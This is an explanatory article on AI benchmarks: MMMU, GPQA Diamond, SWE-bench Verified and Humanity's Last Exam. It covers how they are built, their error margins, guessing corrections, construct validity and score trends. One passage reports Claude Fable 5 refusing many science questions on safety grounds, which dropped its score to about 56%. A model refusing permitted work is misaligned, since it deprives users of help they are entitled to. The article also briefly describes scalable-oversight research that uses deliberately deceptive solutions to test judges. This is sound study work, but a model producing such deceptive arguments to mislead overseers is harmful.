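# What gains on professional-exam and software-repair benchmarks measure about AI capability

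## The three kinds of benchmark and how far scores have risen

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Most of the systems researchers now test this way are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, and often images, and produce text or computer code in reply to a prompt. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and much of the public argument about how fast AI is improving relies on them.

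Much of that argument relies on three benchmarks that appeared in 2023. MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) is an exam of about 11,500 college-level questions that pair text with charts, maps, tables or chemical structures. The questions cover six disciplines, from art and design to engineering. A sample question from Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) consists of an image and four possible explanations for the trend it shows: migration into Central Asia, pathogens spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, or famine after failed harvests.

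GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. A chemistry question might name a starting compound and a series of reagents, then ask which of four very similar products would result. Developers mostly report results on the Diamond set, the 198 hardest questions.

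SWE-bench tests software repair. Its 2,294 tasks come from real issues, mostly bug reports, that users filed against popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the project's code and the text of the issue and must write a patch, or change to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes automated tests that the model does not see. For example, a user might report that a date-reading function crashes on an empty entry, and the model must find and fix the faulty lines without breaking anything else. Most published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. According to SWE-bench, human annotators checked that each of these has a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it.

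### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The three benchmarks became prominent together when the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), listed them first among its technical highlights. In about a year, the best score had risen by 18.8 percentage points on MMMU (from 59.4% to 78.2%), 48.9 points on GPQA Diamond (from 38.8% to 87.7%) and 67.3 points on SWE-bench Verified (from 4.4% to 71.7%).

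OpenAI's o1 held the new MMMU record, and its successor o3 held the other two. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. GPT-4, which held the earlier GPQA record, was not trained to do this. Stanford HAI found that o1 cost nearly six times as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and was 30 times slower. Some of the rise in scores therefore came from using more computation on each answer.

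Scores have kept rising since. The table gives the latest top result for each benchmark. Two of the three results come from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis (*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*), companies that run other developers' models through a common procedure. The SWE-bench result is a launch figure that Polinder (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* three days after the model's release.

| Benchmark and version | Items | Latest top score | Model (developer) | Date | Who ran the test |
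|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | about 1,700 | 90.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.3% | GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" setting (OpenAI) | October 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 96.0% | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Launch figure, via Polinder |

The MMMU row does not exactly continue the 2025 series. The 78.2% for o1 was a score on the validation set of the original exam, while the Vals results are for MMMU-Pro, a revision meant to remove shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the Vals results simply as MMMU, so the switch is easy to miss. On MMMU-Pro, o1 scored 77.4%, which is weak evidence, from one model, that the two versions are about equally hard. If that holds for other models too, the top score has risen by about 13 points since o1.

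A SWE-bench score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a working environment. For its 2026 report, Stanford HAI kept only the SWE-bench Verified runs in which every model used the same agent program. The best score among those, as of February 2026, was 76.8%, from Claude 4.5 Opus. (A figure "close to 100%" elsewhere in that chapter is not an accuracy but a percentage of a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same items.) The difference between 76.8% and July's 96.0% reflects newer models and possibly better scaffolds. The scaffold's share of that difference is hard to measure but unlikely to be trivial. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly when the research group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text length in February 2026.

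Still, the Opus 5 result is in line with those of other Claude models. R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, taking its figures from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models.

Benchmarks with scores this high become saturated, meaning the top scores are so close to the highest attainable score that the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro on new models for this reason. Nine models on its final list score between 88.0% (Qwen 3.8 Max) and 89.1% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and Vals AI estimates that chance alone moves a score by about one point.

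### How precise a score is

The reason chance comes in at all is that the items are a sample. Had the GPQA team written a different 198 questions of the same kind, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Treat each item as an independent trial that the model passes with probability p. One trial then has variance p(1 − p), the average of n trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

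SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 198 questions at 96%, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198), or about 1.4 percentage points. For 500 tasks at 80%, it is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The customary 95% range extends two standard errors either way, so it is roughly 93% to 99% for the first score and 76% to 84% for the second. The first range is approximate because the true range is lopsided close to 100%. The formula agrees well with practice. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives that model 89.31% on MMMU-Pro with a margin of 0.74 points, and the formula gives 0.75 for 1,700 questions.

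By these figures, most of the top models are too close to rank. Claude Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified by half a point, or two or three tasks out of 500, and the standard error is about 0.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a single question is worth half a point. The top three scores at Artificial Analysis are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, all within one standard error of each other. Artificial Analysis must be averaging several passes through the questions, because a single pass can't produce 96.3%: 190 correct answers make 96.0% and 191 make 96.5%. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from using only 198 questions.

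The early jumps are too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. On GPQA, scores rose 48.9 points, from 38.8% to 87.7%, and the standard errors of those two scores combine to about 4.2 points.

Competing models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set tends to shift their scores in the same direction. Comparing the models question by question can therefore detect smaller differences than the standard error formula suggests. The standard error also covers only the choice of questions, not wrong answer keys or contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions or their answers in a model's training data.

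### Correcting for guesses

Low scores on multiple-choice tests flatter the test-taker. Random picks among four options earn about 25% on GPQA, so GPT-4's 38.8% was closer to knowing nothing than it looks. The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answer to some share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives:

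k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Setting c to 0.25 lowers GPT-4's score from 38.8% to 18.4% and o3's from 87.7% to 83.6%, so the one-year rise grows from 49 points to 65. GPT-6 Astra's score falls from 96.3% to 95.1%.

SWE-bench needs no such adjustment, because a random patch has practically no chance of passing the tests. The raw scores rose 67 points on software repair and 49 on science questions, but the two gains are nearly equal once the science scores are adjusted.

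The correction is crude, though, because a model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, and the formula counts part of that as knowledge. The correction also multiplies the standard error by the same factor as differences between scores, raising it from 1.4 points to about 1.9 for a model at 96%.

### Construct validity

A test can produce precise scores and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

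Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the builders of language-model benchmarks ensure that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for relevant keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. The questions covered, in turn, the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to capture, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim the builders draw from the result.

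Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Only about two benchmarks in five therefore rested on a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although the basic calculation is simple.

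These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Whether a definition is "contested" is presumably one of the harder judgements to reproduce. The review also covers only what papers reported, and a benchmark may measure its target well even if its builders never said so. Even so, 16.0% is low enough that readers should expect to work out error margins themselves.

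GPQA measures something narrower than what it is meant to test. Stanford HAI described its purpose as testing "general, multisubject AI reasoning", but the task is to answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences, and the metric is whether the chosen letter matches the key. A reader who takes the score as a measure of general reasoning has to assume that choosing the right letter reflects reasoning, and that this reasoning extends to other subjects and kinds of task.

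### Four claims that one score may support

Suppose a company announces that its model has scored 96% on one of these benchmarks. People use such a number to support at least four statements:

1. The system solves these items.
2. It has the skill that the items sample.
3. It can do the related job.
4. It reasons generally at human level.

Showing that a system solves the items requires only sound grading and a clear description of the system, but mistakes are still possible. Claude Fable 5 refuses many science questions on safety grounds, so Vals ran it with an option that passes refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Together they scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score drops to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. Both scores are correct. They differ by 38 points, more than the entire gain that made MMMU prominent,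 because they describe different systems under different scoring rules.

Claiming that the system has the underlying skill also requires showing that the items represent that skill fairly and that the model had not seen them before. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Such a contest uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. SWE-bench Verified has a similar slant, because its annotators kept tasks with clear descriptions, while many bug reports are unclear. In the figures that R&D World collected, Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks. Reporting its repair skill as a single percentage therefore requires specifying the kind of repair.

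Jobs include work that benchmark items don't. Software engineers, for example, decide which bugs deserve attention, ask users what they meant, and deal with the problems caused by hasty fixes. Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench is the closest to paid work because its issues are real. This is unusual, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. GPQA is much less like paid work because scientists' jobs don't consist of choosing among four options. Claims about jobs need evidence from outside the benchmark that systems with higher scores do the work better.

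The boldest claim is about general human-level reasoning, and it appears in MMMU's full title, which ends with "for Expert AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The term has no agreed definition. According to Stanford HAI, some computer scientists use it to mean a system that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, while others mean one that learns new skills efficiently, including skills its makers never prepared it for. A high score on any of these benchmarks is some evidence of breadth, but only within the subjects tested. It is very little evidence of efficient learning, because accuracy doesn't reflect how many examples a model needed to learn a skill.

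## How multidisciplinary exam benchmarks are built and scored

Like the older, text-only benchmark MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), MMMU consists of questions from exams and textbooks and is scored by counting right answers. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had university students gather 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many are practice material for real exams, such as the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. One medicine question describes a patient with abnormal blood results after thyroid surgery and asks damage to which of four vessels would explain them. In a law question, a salesman drives past a sign warning off salesmen and is hurt by an explosive charge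 that the homeowner buried in the driveway. The model must pick the option that correctly states whether the salesman can recover damages, and why.

Hendrycks and colleagues showed each model up to five solved examples, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". They took the model's choice to be whichever of A, B, C or D it assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text, so the model could not reason in writing first. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9% overall, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

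MMLU is now saturated. Leading models were already scoring above 90% when *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* in January 2026. Some of the questions that models still miss have wrong answer keys, so a one-point lead on MMLU is weak evidence of greater knowledge.

### How the MMMU team collected its questions

In *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) kept the exam format and added images. They chose subjects from common university majors, keeping only those in which images normally carry information. This excluded law and linguistics, so MMMU has no counterpart to MMLU's bar-exam questions. The remaining 30 subjects fall into six disciplines: science, business, technology and engineering, art and design, humanities and social science, and health and medicine.

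More than 50 university students then collected questions in their own subjects from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. Yue and colleagues told the students to prefer questions whose answers were printed elsewhere, such as at the back of the book, to lower the risk that models had already seen a question together with its answer. The students gathered about 13,000 questions. The team removed duplicates, corrected the formatting, rated each question's difficulty and dropped the easiest tenth or so, which left 11,550.

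The images fall into 30 types, including diagrams, tables, paintings, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. Early models did comparatively well on photos and paintings, which are common in training data, but some scored close to chance on sheet music and geometric shapes.

Yue and colleagues divided the questions into three sets. The development set has 150 questions, five per subject, which serve as worked examples in prompts. The validation set has 900, thirty per subject, for adjusting prompts and settings. The remaining 10,500 form the test set. Developers often report the validation score, which has a standard error of about 1.4 points with 900 questions. It may also be slightly inflated if the developer tried several prompts on the validation set.

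The choice of set also changes how much each subject counts. Every question has equal weight, and the test set has 2,784 questions on technology and engineering but only 947 on humanities and social science. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 41.7% on the first group, 76.3% on the second and 55.7% on the whole test set. It would have scored 59.9% if each discipline had counted equally.

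### From one question to a score

About 94% of MMMU's questions are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, and the rest require a number or short phrase. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a revision of the benchmark, reprints one of its history questions, which shows a political cartoon. A standing figure represents the Grange, a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation, and the question is which group supported it most strongly. The options are (A) Western farmers, (B) urban immigrants, (C) wealthy industrialists and (D) middle-class managers.

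The model receives the cartoon, the question and the options, and writes a reply of any length. The reply might include a few sentences about what the Grange was before choosing A. A scoring program then searches the reply for wording that announces a final answer, extracts the letter A and compares it with the key. The letters match, so the model gets one mark, which would raise its score on the 900-question validation set by 0.11 percentage points. A reply that reached A through bad reasoning would get the same mark, because the program scores only the final answer.

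If the scoring program finds no valid answer in a model's reply to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random. For open questions, it marks an unreadable reply wrong. Because 94% of the questions are multiple-choice, a model that replied only with gibberish would still score around 23.5%, a quarter of 94%.

Failed extraction seems to have mattered little in practice. When Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 of GPT-4V's errors, they traced only 1% to the extraction step. They attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. (The sample contained only wrong answers, so it could not show how often a random pick had earned a mark.)

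The wording of the prompt can matter much more. On MMMU-Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when prompted to answer directly and 55.0% when prompted to reason step by step. Yue, Zheng and colleagues ran both prompts on every model and reported the better result.

### Shortcuts in the format

Answering the Grange question doesn't require the cartoon. Llama-3-70B, a model that can't process images, answered it correctly using only the text and what it had learned about the Grange in training. The question is therefore an adequate test of American history but not of reading a picture.

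Enough MMMU questions could be answered without their images to affect overall scores. GPT-4 scored 33.8% on the test set when given only the text, about ten points above random choice. GPT-4V, which also received the images, scored 22 points higher, so most of its margin over chance depended on seeing them.

A biology question has a different flaw. It shows a virus infecting a bacterium and asks the model to label the five stages, marked A to E in the figure. Only one of the four options lists the stages in their natural order, from attachment to the bursting of the cell. Llama-3-70B wrote that it could not see the image but still picked that option. Recognising the order took some biology but did not require the figure, which could have used the letters in any order.

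A model can also improve its odds by eliminating wrong options, though this helps less when there are many. Ruling out two of four options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%, while ruling out two of ten raises it only from 10% to 12.5%.

### How MMMU-Pro closes them

Yue, Zheng and colleagues built MMMU-Pro from the original questions in three steps. First, they removed questions that models could answer without the image. They ran four text-only models on every question ten times, requiring an answer even when a model responded that it needed the image. They counted a model as able to answer a question if it answered correctly more than five times. They dropped any question that at least three of the four models could answer and drew 1,800 from the rest, 60 per subject.

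This rule guards well against luck if every attempt is an independent guess. A model guessing among four options gets six or more out of ten right only about 2% of the time, and three models would almost never do so on the same question. But models tend to repeat their answers. If each model gave the same guess all ten times, it would be right on a quarter of the questions, and at least three of the four models would be right together on about 5% of them. The filter may therefore have discarded some sound questions, though this does little harm when thousands are left.

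The team then raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o generated the new wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730. Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen, varying the fonts and backgrounds, and photographed it or took a screenshot. In this version the model receives only the picture and has to find and read the question in it.

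The table shows how four models from 2024 fared as the changes accumulated.

| Model | MMMU (validation) | Filtered, four options | Filtered, ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 65.8% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
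| Random choice | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two columns. The models the team tested scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on it than on MMMU.

GPT-4o's largest single drop, 10.7 points, came when the number of options rose from four to ten. Part of the drop occurred because extra options make lucky guesses less likely. Applying the guessing correction from the previous section, with the random-choice scores as c, gives GPT-4o 53.0% with four options and 47.2% with ten. The corrected drop is about six points, so nearly half of the raw drop came from losing lucky guesses. The rest presumably came from harder elimination and more tempting wrong answers.

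Putting the question inside the image lowered GPT-4o's score by another 4.3 points and that of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, by 14 points. Yue, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble handling text, picture and question all at once. Reading the letters was apparently not the problem, since most models could transcribe the text accurately, and asking them to do so before answering barely changed their scores.

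A score labelled "MMMU-Pro" is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. Vals AI uses the four-option version, which the MMMU-Pro team ran only for comparison. Artificial Analysis, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, runs 1,730 questions with ten options, half of the official 3,460. GPT-4o's four-option score was almost 13 points above its official one, though the gap is probably smaller for models near 90%. The comparison with o1 also needs qualifying, because its scores on MMMU and on the four-option version differed by less than a point, while the three strongest models in the table lost four to five points.

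### When the options give the answer away

Researchers often test for shortcuts by showing a model only the options, without the question. If it picks the right one more often than chance, they conclude that the options contain clues. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too harsh. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a shallow trick and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the missing question was about recycling and answer that, using the knowledge the question was meant to test.

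To distinguish shortcuts from answers reached by inferring the question, Balepur and colleagues gave only the answer options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model chose an answer and then guessed the question. Another model judged whether the guess matched the real question in meaning. The researchers used a majority vote and counted an item as having a shortcut only when the models found the right answer without recovering the question. The best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked, so the resulting percentages are estimates.

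They applied the test to 12 text-only benchmarks. In SIQA, a test of social common sense written by crowdworkers, 21% of the items had shortcuts. Across all the flaws they looked for, including bad writing, exams designed by teachers generally did better than questions written by crowdworkers or generated by models. This is mildly reassuring about MMMU, which was not among the 12 but took most of its questions from teaching material.

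MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, used a language model to write additional wrong answers. Scores fell as intended, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the new options were implausible and, worse, some were also correct. A model that chooses a second correct answer is marked wrong. MMMU-Pro used much the same method with more human checking, so the same defect could explain some of the drop in its scores with ten options, though how much can't be determined from the scores alone.

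### Humanity's Last Exam

Another way to prevent shortcuts is to remove the answer options from most questions. In Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, about three quarters of the 2,500 questions require a short answer, such as a number or a name. The rest are multiple-choice. Of all the questions, 14% require the model to interpret an image.

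The questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 976 of the 2,158 text-only questions, or 45%, are in mathematics. A model could therefore raise its HLE score a great deal by improving only at mathematics.

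HLE's filter sets it apart. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tested every submission on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, before any person reviewed it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these against a rubric and helped the writers improve them, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. They kept some questions private to check later whether models had been fitted to the public ones.

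In spring 2025 the organisers also removed questions that were easy to look up. They identified questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, then inspected each one by hand. The search models they used, from OpenAI and Perplexity, were much weaker than current ones, so some questions they kept may be easy to look up now.

HLE's short-answer grading, which it calls "exact match", compares answers by meaning. Scale uses a language model, o3-mini, to extract the final answer and compare it with the key. If the key is a fraction and the model gives a decimal, the grade depends on how many digits the grader requires. Changes in grading can move scores a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including HLE, and attributed a slight rise in scores to more robust grading.

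Models must also state how confident they are in each answer. Scale compares this confidence with their accuracy and reports the typical gap as the calibration error. The early models had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points, which means they were highly confident in answers that were nearly always wrong. The top model on Scale's leaderboard in autumn 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

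### From 8% to 74%

The best result Phan and colleagues reported on the full set was 8.0%, from o1. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, reached about 25%. By February 2026 the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). Later that year Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* with 55.5%, again with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused. Scale's top score was similar, at 54.8% with a margin of 1.9 points.

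In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which on such tests usually means web search and running code (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The 8% was without tools. Some of the nearly 19-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 therefore probably comes from the tools, but the size of that share can't be worked out from the two scores. The rise to about 55% is a better guide to what models can do unaided.

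HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis asks each question once, without tools, and has a language model check the answer against the key. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, published in October 2026, reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5 had scored 54.9% on the full exam, but the 13-point difference does not measure progress because both the model and the selection of questions changed. The smaller set is also a little less precise, with a standard error of about 1.5 points at that score, against 1.0 for 2,500 questions.

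### What choosing failed questions does to later gains

An exam made of questions that models have failed will start with low scores, however much the models know. Correct answers from o1 and other models caused questions to be removed, so o1's 8% score is not the share of expert questions it could answer.

Even the 8% is partly due to chance. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of answering a question correctly on any try. It has an 80% chance of failing the single try that decides whether the question goes forward, and if it fails, it still has a one-in-five chance on the next try. The model will therefore score above zero on questions it has just failed, without having improved. Phan and colleagues give this as a reason models scored above zero, and warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

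The filter also makes later gains look steeper. About 19% of submissions passed it (13,000 of 70,000), so the models had already dealt with the other 81%. Suppose that a newer model can still answer all of those, and that the published questions are typical of the ones that passed. If h is its score on HLE and f is the share that passed, its score on the whole pool of submissions would be

S = (1 − f) + f × h

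With f at 0.186, raising h from 8% to 74.2% raises S from about 83% to 95%. The 66-point gain on HLE corresponds to a 12-point gain on all the questions contributors submitted.

This rough calculation probably understates the gain. The filter removed a short-answer question if any of several models solved it, so no single early model could have answered the full 81%. Human reviewers also rejected most of the 13,000, and some of the 70,000 must have been careless attempts. Even so, HLE measures progress on the questions in the pool that 2024 models could not answer, where there was the most room to improve.

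The gain is still real, because models now answer most of a set of questions that earlier models failed. Scores have also risen steeply on tests whose questions were not chosen because models failed them. One such test is MATH, a set of problems from existing mathematics competitions, released in 2021. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Scale AI that the best score on MATH went from under 10% to over 90% in three years.

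The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes as a hard one. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, links the errors that outside researchers found in HLE's chemistry and biology questions to this selection method. Such questions lower early scores and limit how high later scores can go.

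HLE's makers expect leading models to reach that limit on the original exam, so they maintain a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they correct as experts report problems. In September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from a private set. The replacements lower scores for the same reason the original filter did, so a model may score lower on HLE-Rolling than on the 2025 exam without being less capable.

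## How graduate-level science questions are written, checked and scored

GPQA, which David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released in November 2023, counts a question as hard if well-educated people from other fields get it wrong even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam instead uses failure by AI models as its criterion, which makes its early scores artificially low. Early GPQA scores are not lowered in this way because models played no part in selecting the questions.

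### From first draft to Diamond set

Rein and colleagues hired specialists who held PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry or were working towards one. Every question went through five stages:

1. A specialist wrote the question, four options and an explanation of the right answer.
2. A second specialist in the same field answered it, then read the explanation and suggested improvements.
3. The writer revised the question.
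4. A third specialist answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried it, with unrestricted use of the web.

The outsiders spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Their accuracy was only 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), compared with 25% for blind guessing. After the correction for guessing, that amounts to knowing about 12% of the answers.

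Writers earned more when the specialists answered correctly, which discouraged vague or mistaken questions, and when the non-experts answered wrongly, which discouraged easy ones. Either bonus alone would have backfired, because writers could have earned the first with easy questions and the second with questions that had no clear answer. *QuALITY* (2021), an earlier set of questions about long texts, had a similar rule. It paid writers an extra $1.20 for a question only if most checkers agreed with the answer, most found the question clear, and most people answering at speed got it wrong.

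The process produced an extended set of 546 questions. The main set of 448 excludes questions with weaker evidence that they were both sound and difficult. The Diamond set contains the 198 questions that both specialist checkers, but no more than one of the three non-experts, answered correctly.

Three non-experts' answers are weak evidence of how hard a single question is. If each non-expert had a 60% chance of answering correctly, the question would still meet the "at most one" condition about 35% of the time. Some Diamond questions may therefore not be hard for non-experts, even though the set as a whole is.

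The 34% figure can't be the non-experts' score on the Diamond set, although Artificial Analysis and others report it as that. If at most one in three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, their score on the set was at most 33.3%. The 34% must come from a larger set, as must the 65% usually reported with it for experts.

### Why the makers wanted questions that defeat non-experts

Rein and colleagues built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In a typical experiment, a non-expert judges the answer to a question with help from a model. The model might criticise a proposed solution, or two models might argue for different answers. Researchers then check whether the help made the judge more accurate or only more confident. GPQA supplies questions for these experiments that have trustworthy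 answers the judge can't simply look up.

One version, called sandwiching, uses a model that does better than unaided non-experts but worse than experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Diamond set for this work. It pairs each question with a correct solution in numbered steps and a deceptive one that argues for a wrong option. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and specialists rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler. The dataset records where the first error occurs, so researchers can tell whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason.

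GPQA was hard and a program could grade it quickly, which suited it to these experiments and also made it a convenient measure of progress. GPQA Diamond was one of the first two tests on Epoch AI's public benchmarking hub when it opened (Epoch AI, 2024). Epoch AI explained that both tests were easy to run, not yet saturated and already in frequent use. Developers had also begun to feature GPQA when they launched models. Models now score too high on GPQA for sandwiching, so anyone repeating those experiments with it has to use a weaker model.

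### One question worked through

A physics question from the dataset describes two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose the energy difference that would make them clearly distinguishable: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV).

A solver first has to recall that a short-lived state has no perfectly sharp energy. Its energy spreads over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ is a constant of nature, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV-seconds. The calculation is then short:

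- State lasting 10⁻⁹ seconds: 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 10⁻⁹ = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV
- State lasting 10⁻⁸ seconds: 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 10⁻⁸ = 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ eV

The energy difference must be clearly larger than the width of the wider level. Only 10⁻⁴ eV meets this condition, at about 150 times that width.

A solver can reach the answer faster by elimination, without the formula or the constant. A larger difference is always easier to see, so if 10⁻⁸ eV were enough, 10⁻⁴ eV would be enough too, and the question would have two right answers. The largest option must therefore be correct.

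Most of the questions have no shortcut to the answer. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reprints a genetics example in which one person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele, a gene variant that does harm only when a person inherits two copies. The solver has to find the share of people who carry one copy and stay healthy. If q is the frequency of the variant, q² is 1/400, so q is 1/20 and the share of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. The wrong options are 1/400 (q²), 20/400 (q) and 19/400 (the correct calculation without the factor of two), so a solver who stops early or forgets to double will still find a matching option.

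As on MMMU, only the final letter is scored. Some graders are also strict about format, and Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that doesn't follow it. This is why Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, ten points below random guessing.

### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared. In Vals AI's runs, which all use the same procedure, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3% and the November version 53.8%. OpenAI's first reasoning models scored much higher, with o1 at 73.2% and o3 at 84.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7% in its November 2025 version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 95.5%.

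Scores have since risen by about two questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at Artificial Analysis. On 19 November 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many developers' models, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5%, or 191 of 198 questions correct. Some of the seven it missed may be unfair, since Recchia and colleagues' specialists also disputed the answers to seven questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

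### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models differ from earlier ones in how they are trained and how they answer. During training, developers give the model many problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics and programming, and the model writes several attempts at each. A program compares the final answers with the key, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce text like the successful attempts. Nobody has to grade the working, so developers can repeat this on a huge scale. Models trained this way tend to write longer solutions, check intermediate results and start again when an approach fails.

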